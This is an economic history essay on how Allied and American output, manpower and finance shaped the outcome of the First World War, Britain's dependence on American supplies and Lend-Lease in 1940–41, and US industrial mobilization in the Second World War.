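With the United States in place of Russia, the three Allied powers had 182 million people, down from 259 million, but 40 per cent more output and twice the output per head. Including colonies and smaller allies, the Allied advantage in GDP rose from 2.9 to 1 in 1914 to 3.2 to 1 in 1916 and 4.6 to 1 in 1918, but the 1918 figure includes China, which contributed little to the fighting.

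Niall Ferguson thinks Britain's entry settled the result and blames mismanagement for the Allies' slowness to win, as Broadberry notes in a VoxEU column. His case rests on the early GDP ratios, which depend on Russia. Without Russia or a replacement, Britain and France have a combined GDP of $365 billion at 1913 levels against $345 billion for Germany and Austria-Hungary, an advantage of only 6 per cent. Adding Italy raises the advantage to about 30 per cent.

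These calculations assume that output stayed the same during the war, but by 1918 British GDP had risen by 15 per cent, while France's had fallen by 36 per cent, Germany's by 18 and Austria's by 27. On those figures Britain and France, without Italy, would have been about a quarter ahead. That might have been enough to hold out, and perhaps to win eventually, but it would not have made victory inevitable. This estimate also assumes that Britain and France could still have paid for American goods.

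The United States used only about a fifth of its output for the war, but its economy was so large that in 1918 this came to about $127 billion in the same units, more than all German government spending (about $100 billion). Much of the American money went to ships and weapons that arrived too late, so this comparison overstates what reached the front.

### Who stopped the German spring offensives?

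Germany could move troops west once Russia had stopped fighting, and for a few months it had more infantry in France than the Allies. General Erich Ludendorff, who directed German strategy, told his staff in November 1917 that they must attack early in 1918, before the Americans could arrive in strength. The first of five offensives began on 21 March 1918.

The British and French armies stopped the first two German offensives of 1918 almost unaided. Ayres counts about 2,200 Americans in the March battle and about 500 in the April attack in Flanders. In March the Germans came within twelve miles of the railway centre of Amiens. The third offensive began on 27 May and reached the river Marne, on the way to Paris, in four days. The Americans made their first important contribution in this battle, with about 27,500 men taking part. One division and parts of two others helped to block the advance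 at Château-Thierry, and the Second Division went on to retake Belleau Wood. Some 85,000 Americans fought in the last offensive, in July, and by then the Germans were making little progress.

Broadberry and Harrison give an economic explanation of the German failure. The attackers were badly clothed and underfed, and many stopped to eat and drink what they found in captured Allied trenches. The Allies had enough material to replace what they had lost and then counter-attack. American goods and credit contributed to that abundance, though few American soldiers were there. But better rations alone would probably not have brought the German army victory, because it had also outrun its supply lines and lost many of its best troops, as attacking armies had done throughout the war.

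The balance of riflemen on the western front shifted quickly in 1918. On 1 April the Germans had 324,000 more than the Allies. The Allies drew level in June, and by 1 November they were more than 600,000 ahead. Ayres attributes the growing Allied lead after June entirely to the Americans, because French and British rifle strength was lower that autumn than in the spring.

### The summer and autumn of 1918

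On 18 July 1918 French and American troops attacked the western side of the bulge the Germans had pushed towards the Marne. About 270,000 Americans took part in the battle that followed, and the Germans never regained the initiative. The British army, led by its Australian and Canadian troops, broke through near Amiens on 8 August, which Ludendorff called the black day of the German army.

General John Pershing, the American commander, had resisted Allied requests to put his men into French and British units, and in September he led the first large attack by an American army. At Saint-Mihiel, 550,000 Americans captured a bulge in the line that the Germans had held for four years and were already preparing to leave. French, British and Italian squadrons supplied about two-thirds of the aircraft. The Meuse-Argonne offensive, which began on 26 September, was much harder. It lasted 47 days and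 involved 1.2 million Americans, who suffered 120,000 casualties. It threatened the railways that supplied much of the German front and kept German divisions from reinforcing other sectors. At their peak in October, the Americans held 101 miles of the western front, nearly a quarter of its length.

The British and French nevertheless did most of the fighting. Historians usually cite figures of about 189,000 prisoners taken by the British and 139,000 by the French between 18 July and the armistice. Ayres credits the Americans with 63,000 for the whole war. At the armistice the French army had 11,638 guns in the field and the American army had 3,008, most of them French. Over the whole war France lost 28 times as many men in battle as the United States did, and Britain lost 18 times as many.

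Gary Sheffield, in *Forgotten Victory* (2001), gives the British army much of the credit for the victories of 1918, arguing that by then it had learned to combine artillery, infantry, tanks and aircraft. John Mosier, in *The Myth of the Great War* (2001), argues that the Americans saved the Allies from defeat, but few specialists have accepted this view, which is hard to reconcile with the numbers for March and April.

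Others, including Broadberry and Harrison, look first to exhaustion inside Germany and argue that its economy failed before its army did. When the war ended in a ceasefire, German troops were still on foreign soil, while people in German cities were going hungry. Economic failure explains why Germany could not continue for long, but it does not alone explain why its leaders gave up in the autumn of 1918, because Germans had been hungry for two years by then and the army had attacked all spring.

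### Why Germany asked for terms

On 29 September Ludendorff and Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg told the Kaiser that Germany must ask for an armistice at once. In the same few days, Bulgaria was leaving the war, which exposed Austria-Hungary from the south. The Americans and French were attacking in the Argonne, and British, Australian and American troops were breaking through the Hindenburg Line, Germany's strongest defensive position. The German government sent its request to President Wilson because it hoped for milder terms from him than from Britain and France.

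Three days later an officer from the high command, Major von dem Bussche, explained the decision to the leaders of the German parliament. He stressed the collapse in the Balkans, Allied tanks and above all the shortage of German reserves. He did not think American soldiers were better than German ones, but he argued that they could take over long stretches of front and so free experienced British and French divisions to attack. The high command had a motive for blaming enemy numbers, since its own offensives had used up the reserves it now lacked. But the Allied rifle counts support his main point, that the Americans were a source of fresh manpower that Germany could not match.

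That supply was going to grow. On 4 October Ferdinand Foch, the French marshal who commanded the Allied armies, met the American Secretary of War to arrange shipments of men and munitions for a campaign in 1919. The American army was planning for 5 million men, and its factories were finally producing guns, tanks and aircraft in quantity, so German leaders could not expect their position to improve if they waited.

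Those who think the British and French did most can reply that these two armies had already beaten the German army by then, and the rifle figures give this some support. An American division had 12,250 riflemen, so even all 42 divisions at full strength would have had about 515,000, fewer than the Allied lead in riflemen on 1 November. By the end, the other Allies had a small advantage on paper without the Americans.

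But they had gained it against an army that had worn itself out in the spring, and Ludendorff had attacked then because the Americans were coming. Without that deadline, Germany could have stayed on the defensive in France, kept its conquests in the east and offered to negotiate. Britain and France would then have faced a fresher German army with less money, no American troops and a much smaller advantage in output. They might well have held on through 1919 without winning.

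## How did Britain come to depend on American factories in 1940 and 1941?

By the time France fell in June 1940, the British army had escaped from Dunkirk without most of its equipment. Italy had just entered the war on Germany's side, and together the two had larger armed forces than Britain. The rest of the empire sent troops, but the United Kingdom still had to provide more than three-quarters of the empire's military manpower and an even larger share of its weapons. The British government therefore decided to buy as much as it could from American factories, as fast as it could, although it knew that its dollars would run out long before the war ended, as they did about nine months later.

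### Cash and carry

Between 1935 and 1939 Congress passed a series of Neutrality Acts to keep the United States out of another European war. Many Americans blamed their country's entry into the First World War on the arms trade, the sinking of American ships and the loans to the Allies. To address these causes, as Hancock and Gowing (1949) explain in the chapter *Cash and Carry* of their official history *British War Economy*, Congress banned arms sales to countries at war, kept American merchant ships out of combat zones and made foreign buyers take ownership of their goods before shipping them. The Johnson Act of 1934 had already stopped Americans from lending to governments that were behind on their debts to the United States, including Britain, which had stopped paying its First World War debt in 1933.

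On 4 November 1939, two months into the war, Congress lifted the ban on arms sales but kept the other neutrality rules. Under this system, called "cash and carry", a country at war could buy American weapons if it paid at once and took them away in non-American ships. The rules were the same for both sides, but Germany could not use them because the British and French navies controlled the Atlantic. Britain had borrowed in New York in 1915 and 1916 but could no longer do so. It could not even borrow against the American shares it owned, so it had to sell them.

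Britain was mainly short of American dollars, because most suppliers outside the United States accepted pounds. Australia, India, Egypt and the other members of the sterling area, a group of countries that kept their monetary reserves in London, let the pounds they earned pile up there. Argentina agreed to similar terms in October 1939. Canada was outside the sterling area but also accepted large amounts of pounds.

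### The money runs out

The British Treasury began the war with about £450 million in gold and another £200–250 million in American securities that it could sell fairly quickly. British investors owned more than £3 billion of foreign assets, but over half of these were in the sterling area and would have been hard to sell to Americans. The Treasury was planning for a three-year war and thought it could spend about £150 million of its reserves a year, plus £70–80 million from selling securities. Britain therefore bought mostly steel, oil and machine tools from the United States and tried to make the weapons at home.

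The Treasury gave up this caution as France fell. On 15 May 1940 Winston Churchill, who had been prime minister for five days, told President Roosevelt that Britain would pay dollars for as long as it could, and that he hoped the Americans would then "give us the stuff all the same". In June Britain took over France's contracts with American firms, at a cost of about $800 million. Until then the only large Allied purchases of American arms had been aircraft orders worth about $614 million, according to Hall's *North American Supply* (1955), another British official history.

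The Bank of England's internal history of the war lists the gold and American dollars the Bank held at the end of each quarter. The table adds the two together.

| Date | Gold and US dollars, £ million |
|---|---|
| 2 September 1939 | 492 |
| 31 December 1939 | 528 |
| 31 March 1940 | 487 |
| 30 June 1940 | 388 |
| 30 September 1940 | 220 |
| 31 December 1940 | 103 |
| 31 March 1941 | 66 |

In the third quarter of 1940 Britain lost £168 million, more than the Treasury had meant to spend in a year. A Treasury memorandum of August 1940, printed in the Bank of England's *Financial Relations with the U.S.A*, warned that at this rate the gold would be gone by the end of December. It also recommended keeping some gold even after American help arrived, because other countries might stop accepting pounds if Britain had none left.

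Accounts differ on how low Britain's gold and dollar reserves fell. The Treasury counted £82 million at the end of 1940 and called this "theoretical bankruptcy". A British White Paper, which New Zealand's *Evening Post* summarized in *Gold and Dollars* (1945), gave £3 million for April 1941. The White Paper probably subtracted what Britain owed, while the Bank's table does not. Even the highest of these figures would not have paid for another year of American supplies.

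American officials were slow to believe that Britain was running out of dollars. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, told reporters in July 1940 that the British had "plenty of money". Roosevelt kept suggesting that they sell their investments in Latin America, many of which had paid no dividends for years. Under this pressure, Britain sold the American Viscose Corporation, a profitable rayon maker owned by the British firm Courtaulds, at a heavy loss. In January 1941 an American cruiser collected nearly $150 million of gold from South Africa.

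### What the orders built

Early in 1940 the British and French governments agreed to spend more of their dollars on American aircraft. But American firms had few modern aircraft to sell, so most of the money went toward enlarging their factories. The aircraft the two governments ordered came too late for France. Britain took over the orders and added many of its own.

By the time Lend-Lease began in March 1941, the British government had spent about $3.2 billion in the United States on weapons, ships, machine tools, metals and factories. More than half went on aircraft, engines and the materials for them. Many contracts included large advance payments, sometimes 60 per cent of the price, which firms could use to expand. Britain also paid directly for well over $200 million of new plant. In the First World War it had usually paid for new factories through higher prices for goods, but this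 time it normally owned the plant and could sell it later.

| British-financed plant in the United States | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|
| Aircraft engines | over 80 |
| Explosives (paid by the end of 1940) | 37 |
| Shipyards | 17 |
| Tanks | about 16 |

Hall gives these figures and describes some of the projects. The Packard car company received about $20 million to produce the Merlin, the British engine that powered the Spitfire. In June 1940 a company set up by the British government hired the chemical firm DuPont to build an explosives plant at Memphis. DuPont finished it in six months, and deliveries began in January 1941. Britain also paid for the industrialist Henry Kaiser's first shipyard at Richmond, California, and British experts chose the site. Most of the firms that received the tank orders had never built a tank.

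These sums were small beside later American spending, but they came early. American makers of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, more than doubled their output before Pearl Harbor, and Hall thinks British money and orders were the main reason. He also credits Allied contracts with 40 per cent of the aircraft that American factories made before December 1941. The spending is well documented, though Hall's book is a British official history and may emphasize the British contribution. Because of Allied money and orders, American industry started to convert before the US government was ready to pay for much of the work.

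In October 1940 the American army offered Britain American-type equipment for ten divisions, because Britain would pay for production lines that could later supply American soldiers.

### From destroyers to Lend-Lease

Britain also bought weapons from existing American stocks. In June 1940 the US government released more than half a million old rifles, 85,000 machine guns and several hundred field guns and mortars. To stay within the law, it handed them to manufacturers in part payment for new equipment, and the manufacturers sold them to Britain for cash.

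Churchill had asked for forty or fifty old destroyers in May 1940. The Royal Navy had started April with 189 destroyers, of which thirteen were sunk and thirty-three damaged in the Norwegian campaign and at Dunkirk. Roosevelt at first thought that he needed congressional approval and would not get it. In late July the two governments linked the ships to American leases on naval and air bases in British territories in the western hemisphere, which Roosevelt could present as a gain for American defence. They completed the deal for fifty destroyers on 2 September.

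Neither deal helped Britain pay for new production. In July the British had planned to import $1.9 billion of American goods over the next year, but by October the British Treasury expected to buy nearly $4 billion in a year. On 15 October the British ambassador, Lord Lothian, told Morgenthau that "the red light had gone up about finance". American officials kept telling the British to go ahead, but manufacturers feared that Congress would not support the administration, so they refused large orders or demanded advance payments that Britain could not make. Britain went on receiving goods from its old contracts, but for five months it could place few new ones.

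On 23 November Lothian told the American public, without the Chancellor's permission, that Britain was running out of dollars. To address this, two British purchasing officials suggested on 5 December that the US government, rather than Britain, buy weapons in America and release them to Britain. By then Roosevelt had won re-election and had more freedom to act.

Churchill wrote to Roosevelt on 8 December 1940 that German attacks on shipping could defeat Britain in 1941 however many weapons it bought. He then said that Britain would soon be unable to pay cash for American supplies. He argued that it would be wrong for Britain to win the war for both countries and end it "stripped to the bone".

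On 17 December 1940 Roosevelt proposed lending Britain arms instead of money. He compared this to lending a garden hose to a neighbour whose house was on fire and worrying about getting it back afterwards. The bill went to Congress on 10 January 1941 as an "Act to promote the defense of the United States" and became law on 11 March.

### How Lend-Lease worked

The Lend-Lease Act let the president supply goods to any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. Britain now asked for goods rather than buying them. A committee of ministers in London and the British Supply Council in Washington controlled the requests, according to the Bank of England. If the Americans approved a request, a US department placed the contract and paid for it with money voted by Congress. The goods belonged to the US government before Britain received them.

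*Lend-Lease*, a later chapter of Hancock and Gowing's history, points out that the Lend-Lease Act contained two ideas about what Britain owed in return. One was that Britain was already meeting its obligation by fighting a war that protected the United States. The other was that Britain had received American property and should return it or give something for it. The Act let the president decide, and he could accept payment, goods or "any other direct or indirect benefit".

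The United States did not expect Britain to return shells it had fired or food its people had eaten, but it wanted trade concessions in exchange. In the Master Agreement of February 1942, Britain promised to work with the United States towards ending discriminatory trade practices. American negotiators were thinking chiefly of the lower tariffs that Commonwealth members charged one another. Britain was uneasy about this commitment. After the war, the United States cancelled nearly all the debt.

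Britain also had to limit its exports. American firms complained that British rivals were using free American steel to win customers in South America. In September 1941 the British government promised not to use Lend-Lease materials in exports, except where it could not keep them apart from other supplies. In that case Britain would have to use at least as much of the material at home as Lend-Lease had supplied. American officials checked that Britain kept its promise.

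Britain's dollar reserves began to recover in 1942, partly because American troops were spending dollars in the sterling area. British officials looked for ways to slow the growth because they feared Congress would otherwise cut their aid. Lend-Lease was "not an economic panacea", in the words of the historian Alan Dobson, because the government still worried about its reserves and how it would pay its way in peacetime.

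Britain also supplied American forces without charge, mostly in Britain, under reverse Lend-Lease, which the British called reciprocal aid. It gave them airfields and other buildings, transport, food and 2,100 aircraft. This cost Britain about £1.24 billion, or $5 billion. British officials thought American costs were over 50 per cent higher, which would make the aid worth $7.5 billion or more at American prices.

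### Who received how much

Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, a set of lecture slides, gives these totals, based on work by the statistician R. G. D. Allen.

| Recipient of Lend-Lease, 1941–45 | $ billion | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 30.1 | 69 |
| Soviet Union | 10.7 | 25 |
| Other countries | 2.9 | 7 |
| Total | 43.6 | 100 |

The figures cover goods and services to the end of August 1945, at American cost. Many accounts give a higher total of about $50 billion, which probably includes later deliveries and costs that American officials did not assign to any recipient. Neither total includes Britain's cash purchases of at least $7 billion between 1939 and 1945 or subtracts reverse Lend-Lease.

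"British Empire" here includes the Dominions, India and the colonies. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa together received only about 7 per cent of the empire's share. Munitions accounted for $17.5 billion of the $30.1 billion, food, raw materials, machinery and other goods for $9.1 billion, and services, mainly shipping, for $3.3 billion.

Canada also gave Britain aid. In January 1942 it promised $1 billion of food, materials and munitions as a gift and turned $700 million of British debt into an interest-free loan. *Financial Policy 1939-45* (Sayers, 1956) quotes a Toronto newspaper's calculation that the gift came to $87 for every Canadian. The gift ran out in less than a year, and in 1943 Canada set up a mutual aid programme similar to Lend-Lease.

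### What reached Britain

Congress voted about $14 billion for Lend-Lease before Pearl Harbor, but the whole British Empire received only $1.1 billion of aid in 1941. Hancock and Gowing give estimates by Edward Stettinius, who ran the programme from October 1941, of what the United States sent to Britain and to British forces in Egypt between March and December.

| March–December 1941 | Total sent | Under Lend-Lease |
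|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,400 | fewer than 100 |
| Tanks | 951 | 786 |
| Trucks | 13,000 | about 5,000 |

Food was the largest item in the first year, at $290 million. By weight, it made up only about a fifteenth of Britain's food imports in 1941, but much of it was dried egg, canned meat, cheese and evaporated milk, concentrated foods that took up little room in a ship. British food consumption had fallen to a low level early that year, and the new supplies allowed the Ministry of Food to plan a better diet.

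Britain could import finished steel instead of iron ore, which saved shipping space and labour. But it received few American ships. Between the fall of France and Pearl Harbor, Britain lost shipping equal to at least a third of its summer 1940 tonnage. American yards launched only fifty-three ocean-going ships in 1940, and the first mass-produced Liberty ship followed in September 1941.

The promise of later aid was more useful to Britain that year than the goods. With that promise, the government no longer had to save dollars for the following year and could move workers out of export industries. The index of British export volume (1935 = 100) fell from 91 in the second quarter of 1940 to 44 in the last quarter, when ministers were already counting on American help. By 1943 it was 29, excluding munitions.

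Deliveries were much larger later in the war. In 1944 Britain's imports exceeded its exports by 5.5 per cent of GDP, according to Harrison. This figure understates American help, because reverse Lend-Lease and other British aid count as exports. Still, over the whole war the United Kingdom supplied about 70 per cent of the Commonwealth's munitions, the United States 17 per cent and Canada 10 per cent.

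Britain relied on particular American goods, such as machine tools early in the war and merchant ships later, more than the averages suggest. Imported food was just as important, whoever supplied it. Less than 5 per cent of British workers were in farming in 1939, compared with 27 per cent in Germany, so Britain could put a much larger share of its people into the forces and war industry. The economic historian Kirby puts the gap between Britain's overseas spending and earnings over the whole war at about £10 billion. American and Canadian aid covered £5.4 billion of it. Britain met most of the rest by borrowing, chiefly from the sterling area, and selling investments.

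### Could Britain have fought on without it?

Historians disagree about how desperate Britain's position was. Correlli Barnett argued in *The Collapse of British Power* (1972) that by the end of 1940 Britain was no longer an independent power and could survive only with American support. David Edgerton describes in *Britain's War Machine* (2011) a rich, heavily armed country that drew on supplies from around the world, and he thinks historians have exaggerated its weakness in 1940.

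In July 1940 the Treasury forecast that the sterling area would need about $2.95 billion over the next year to pay the United States, Canada and other countries that wanted dollars or gold. It expected exports to the United States, newly mined gold and credits from Canada and elsewhere to bring in about $1.3 billion, or 45 per cent of this. After Britain doubled its planned American purchases that autumn, the same income would have covered only about a quarter of the total. On these rough figures, once its reserves had gone, Britain could have kept buying some American food, oil and steel, but few American weapons.

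Hancock and Gowing thought that if Britain had had to keep paying for American and Canadian supplies, it would have had a smaller air force and navy, and far fewer divisions for the invasion of Normandy, "if ever there had been a Normandy". More of its people would have had to make exports. They called this a small-to-medium mobilization, and noted that it would have left the country better placed to recover after the war.

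Lend-Lease deliveries were probably decisive for Britain's later ability to go on the offensive, but probably not for its survival in 1941. Britain fought the air battles of 1940 before Lend-Lease existed and got through most of 1941 with little help from it. Its factories, its navy and credit from the empire would probably have let it hold out for some time longer, unless submarines cut off its imports. But if Britain had had to earn the dollars to pay for American supplies, it could hardly have fought its way back into western Europe.

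The British government's choices in 1940 also depended on the expectation of American help. In August the Treasury was already confident that American money would come, whoever won the presidential election. If Roosevelt had ruled it out that summer, ministers could have spent Britain's gold more slowly and kept more workers in export trades. Britain would then have had fewer American aircraft in 1941, and many of the new American plants would have opened later or not at all.

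## How did the United States turn its economy to war production after 1940?

British orders had started to enlarge American arms factories by 1940, but the United States itself was poorly armed. In 1939 its army had fewer than 200,000 men. On manoeuvres that year and the next, soldiers carried broomsticks instead of rifles and used trucks to represent tanks, as Gropman recounts in *Industrial Mobilization*. American factories built some 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, and by 1945 the armed forces had more than 12 million members.

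The government paid for most of the new factories, stopped firms from making cars and many other metal goods, and rationed a few scarce materials. Historians still disagree about how much the rationing helped, and economists about whether factories became more efficient during the war or just used more workers and machines.

### Slack and diversion

American unemployment fell from 10.9 per cent in May 1940, when Germany invaded France, to 1.5 per cent in August 1945, according to Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*. Accounts differ on how quickly it fell. Gropman counts 5 million people still unemployed at the end of 1941, while Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, a study of wartime aircraft plants, describes the economy as close to full employment by then. Part of the difference comes from people on federal relief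 projects, who are counted as unemployed in older statistics.

American GDP kept growing after Pearl Harbor, from $1,094 billion in 1941 to $1,499 billion in 1944, on Harrison's figures at 1990 prices. The table compares war spending with total output year by year to show how much of the war effort came out of this growth. It uses estimates by the economist John Kendrick, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) reprint in *The Paradox of Planning*. The last row shows the output left after war spending.

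| $ billion at 1943 prices | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 135.4 | 155.2 | 173.2 | 190.7 | 205.6 |
| National security spending | 3.0 | 14.4 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| Everything else | 132.4 | 140.8 | 121.5 | 110.3 | 113.6 |

Between 1940 and 1944 war spending rose by $89 billion and GDP by $70 billion, so growth covered almost four-fifths of the increase and the rest came out of other uses. Growth covered the whole increase in 1941 and again in 1944. About half of the extra war spending came out of other uses in 1942 and about two-fifths in 1943, the two years when the war share of output rose fastest, by 31 or 32 percentage points in Harrison's estimate.

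Consumers gave up less than these figures might suggest. Rockoff finds that consumer spending dipped in 1942 but was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. If so, most of the cuts must have fallen on house-building, private investment and civilian government services. The economist Robert Higgs is more sceptical, because official prices understated what people paid under price controls, the quality of goods declined, and nobody could buy a new car or refrigerator at any official price. Real consumption may therefore have fallen, though probably not by much.

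Putting the unemployed to work explains only a small part of the growth. GDP grew by 52 per cent between 1940 and 1944, while the fall in unemployment from 10.9 to 1.5 per cent raised employment by about a tenth. Even if the unemployed had been as productive as everyone else, they would have added only about a fifth of that growth. Much of the rest came from people who had not been looking for work and from longer hours. The share of women in the labour force rose from 27.8 per cent in 1940 to 33.8 per cent in 1945 (Jaworski and Fishback, *World War II*, 2014), and the average week in manufacturing went from about 38 hours to about 45. Factories also had far more plant.

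### Factories the government paid for

After ten years of depression, few firms wanted to build arms factories that might stand empty when the war ended. The government removed most of the risk. In the summer of 1940 Congress let the army and navy negotiate contracts without competitive bidding. Under the usual contract, the government repaid a firm's audited costs and added a fixed fee. In October Congress also let firms write off the cost of war plant against their taxes much faster than usual.

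Where other measures were not enough, the government built factories itself. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, paid for the buildings and machines and leased them to companies, which had an option to buy them at the end of the war. It spent $7 billion on these plants. By June 1945 it owned between 10 and 13 per cent of American industrial capacity, and a much larger share in aircraft, aluminium, magnesium and synthetic rubber. Critics had accused Alcoa, the main American aluminium producer, of expanding too slowly before the war. Once the corporation offered good profits at little risk, Alcoa built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943.

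*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) estimates that government-owned plant added 8 per cent to the capital owned by private manufacturers in 1941, 27 per cent in 1942, 41 per cent in 1943 and 50 per cent in 1944.

Field calculates that barely 5 per cent of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before December 1941, and that factories had by then completed only one in twelve of the aircraft they would build. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, writes that most of the new munitions plants were running before the United States entered the war. That may be true of the specialized shell and explosives plants that the army ordered in 1940, but it cannot be true of war industry as a whole. The year and a half before Pearl Harbor mainly produced contracts, designs, building sites and a trained core of workers, which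 saved a good deal of time later.

### The end of civilian cars

In 1939 car makers used 18 per cent of the country's steel, 80 per cent of its rubber and 34 per cent of its lead. Their sales boomed in 1940 and 1941, partly because defence spending had raised people's incomes. Government economists warned that the country could not go on increasing its output of both cars and weapons. The industry replied that it could convert only a small part of its plant to military work, according to *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential* (Field, 2017). Some officials also feared that workers and factories would stand idle between the last cars and the first arms orders.

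The two sides agreed on a modest cut in August 1941. After Pearl Harbor the government banned sales of new cars from 1 January 1942 and stopped all production of civilian cars and trucks on 22 February. Firms sent half-finished assemblies and many of their specialized tools to be melted down, so they could not easily return to making cars. Dealers still had 520,000 cars, which people could buy only with a permit. Production of refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners also stopped. Car makers resumed civilian production in October 1945.

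The car industry had underestimated how much it could convert, but it was right that conversion would take time. Firms could make army trucks on their existing lines, while tanks and aircraft usually needed new buildings and machines. The industry's engineers and its experience of mass production were often more useful than its factories.

### How much to ask for

Between the wars the army wrote several plans for mobilizing industry. The last, in 1939, was 18 pages long. The planners assumed that mobilization would begin on the day war was declared, and did not expect to arm allies as well. They also wanted to give military officers great power over the economy, which President Roosevelt would not accept. Hacker thinks the plans were still valuable because officers had surveyed factories and worked out which goods would be hardest to get. Gropman, more critical, points out that Roosevelt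 tried four agencies before Pearl Harbor and that all failed.

To plan production, agencies had to know what the armed forces wanted. In July 1941 Roosevelt asked the army and navy to estimate what they would need to defeat the country's likely enemies. Major Albert Wedemeyer prepared the army's part of this estimate, known as the Victory Program. He proposed an army of 8.8 million men with 215 divisions, most of them ready by July 1943. The *Chicago Tribune* published the estimate three days before Pearl Harbor. The army grew to more than 8 million men, close to Wedemeyer's total, but it formed only about 90 divisions because the air forces and supply services took so many men. The historian Jim Lacey argues in *Keep from All Thoughtful Men* (2011) that Wedemeyer's estimate had little influence and that civilian economists did the important work.

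In January 1942 Roosevelt announced production targets well beyond what his advisers thought likely. He wanted 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year, and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks in 1943. The armed forces then added their own requirements for everything else.

The economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, who worked for the new War Production Board, compared these plans with what the economy could produce. Kuznets had helped to develop the national income accounts, so he could compare military demands with total output, as in the table above. He raised the problem in March 1942 and set it out in full that August. He warned that ordering more than the country could make would do more than delay deliveries. Some factories would be completed but have no steel to work on, while others would turn out tanks or ships that lacked a vital part. He wanted the armed forces to cut their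 plans for 1943 or spread them over a longer period.

General Brehon Somervell, the army's head of supply, wrote back that the reports should be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". The economists won most of this argument, which became known as the feasibility dispute. In November 1942 the military chiefs cut the programme for 1943 from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. War production and construction that year came to $79.8 billion. This makes the original programme look well out of reach, although it does not prove that $80 billion was the most the economy could have managed, because by then firms were working to the lower target.

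### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

At first, the government allocated scarce goods by ranking contracts, as the War Industries Board had done in 1918, with A-1 at the top. But no official wanted to be blamed for delaying a project, so officials gave A-1 ratings to almost everything, and contractors passed them on to their suppliers. Soon an A-1 rating allowed a firm to look for materials but did not guarantee that it would get them. Officials added higher grades, but overused those as well.

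The War Production Board, set up in January 1942 under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, inherited this system. Its best-known reform was the Controlled Materials Plan, which the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt designed. It worked in four steps:

1. Seven agencies, including the army, the navy and the office that ran Lend-Lease, told the board how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed.
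2. The board compared their requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a monthly allotment.
3. Each agency cut its programme to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed numbered allotments down to their suppliers, and the mills filled orders that carried a number.

In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of ordinary steel. The board expected mills to make 15.4 million and allotted 16.7 million, 85 per cent of the requests. The agencies then passed on only 15.9 million tons to their contractors, so they had probably asked for more than they needed.

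Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with turning a muddled effort into a success. The most influential account, Eliot Janeway's *The Struggle for Survival* (1951), notes that munitions production nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943 and attributes the increase to the plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that monthly data do not support this argument. The War Production Board announced the plan in November 1942, tried it out from April 1943 and made it compulsory only in July 1943. By then munitions production had reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Using statistical tests, they find that production accelerated sharply in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed at the end of 1943, but they find no general acceleration when the plan came in. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, and both then fell because orders were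 falling.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff also doubt that firms changed their behavior as soon as they heard about the plan, because few people by then trusted the board's announcements, and firms expecting rationing had a reason to hoard steel. Rockoff had earlier accepted the traditional view.

The mobilization has been compared to the California gold rush. The government offered high prices and paid for factories, and firms and workers rushed in. The town next to one Indiana powder plant grew from 800 people to 15,000. Company profits after tax, measured at 1939 prices, rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942. The comparison fits shipbuilding and aluminium well, but aircraft less well. Ilzetzki notes that most aircraft manufacturers earned lower profit margins during the war than before or after it, partly because the law limited them. These manufacturers did receive an enormous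 volume of orders.

The evidence against the Controlled Materials Plan is strong, but it is weaker evidence against government direction in general. The government, rather than market prices or private investors, stopped car production in February 1942 and decided to build most of the new plants. The cuts of November 1942 probably also helped end the desperate steel shortage by the following summer. Prices and profits got firms to produce, but officials had to decide what to produce and how much. Those broad decisions mattered more than the detailed allocation of materials. Harrison reaches a similar view by comparing countries. Japan had tight central controls and still mobilized late, while the Soviet Union moved 44 per cent of its output into the war in two years amid administrative chaos.

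### Learning to build Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo ship that sixteen American yards built to one design. They delivered 2,580 of them in four years, more than anyone had ever built of a single type. Workers welded large sections together on land, and cranes lifted these onto the slipway for final assembly. Labour needs fell dramatically, as the economist Peter Thompson (1997) shows in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*

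| Yard | Hours of labour, first ship | Hours, last ship | Days to build, first ship | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship (Los Angeles) | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 (California) | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield (Baltimore) | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon (Portland) | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

Economists have long treated these ships as the classic example of learning by doing, the idea that workers and managers become more efficient by repeating a task. Earlier studies found that hours per ship fell by between 12 and 24 per cent each time a yard doubled its total output. Calship built 336 Liberty ships, which is a little over eight doublings, so a fall from 1,735,000 hours to 475,000 is about 14 per cent for each doubling.

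Thompson used government records to study what else had changed at Calship. He found that workers laid the first keel in May 1941, while the yard was still under construction. Without the cranes and workshops, they had to do much of the work by hand on the slipway. He estimates that low productivity on roughly the first dozen ships could explain perhaps half of the later improvement. The admiral who supervised the programme said a yard took about a year to reach full production.

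The Calship yard also kept receiving new equipment. The government eventually spent about three times what it had authorized in early 1941 to build the yard. On 16 January 1942 Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, and on the same day the government approved $2.8 million for more workshops and welding equipment. The same thing happened in June, with a contract for 60 ships and $1.9 million, mainly for bigger cranes. Thompson argues from these dates that new orders, rather than lessons learned on the job, led to the investment.

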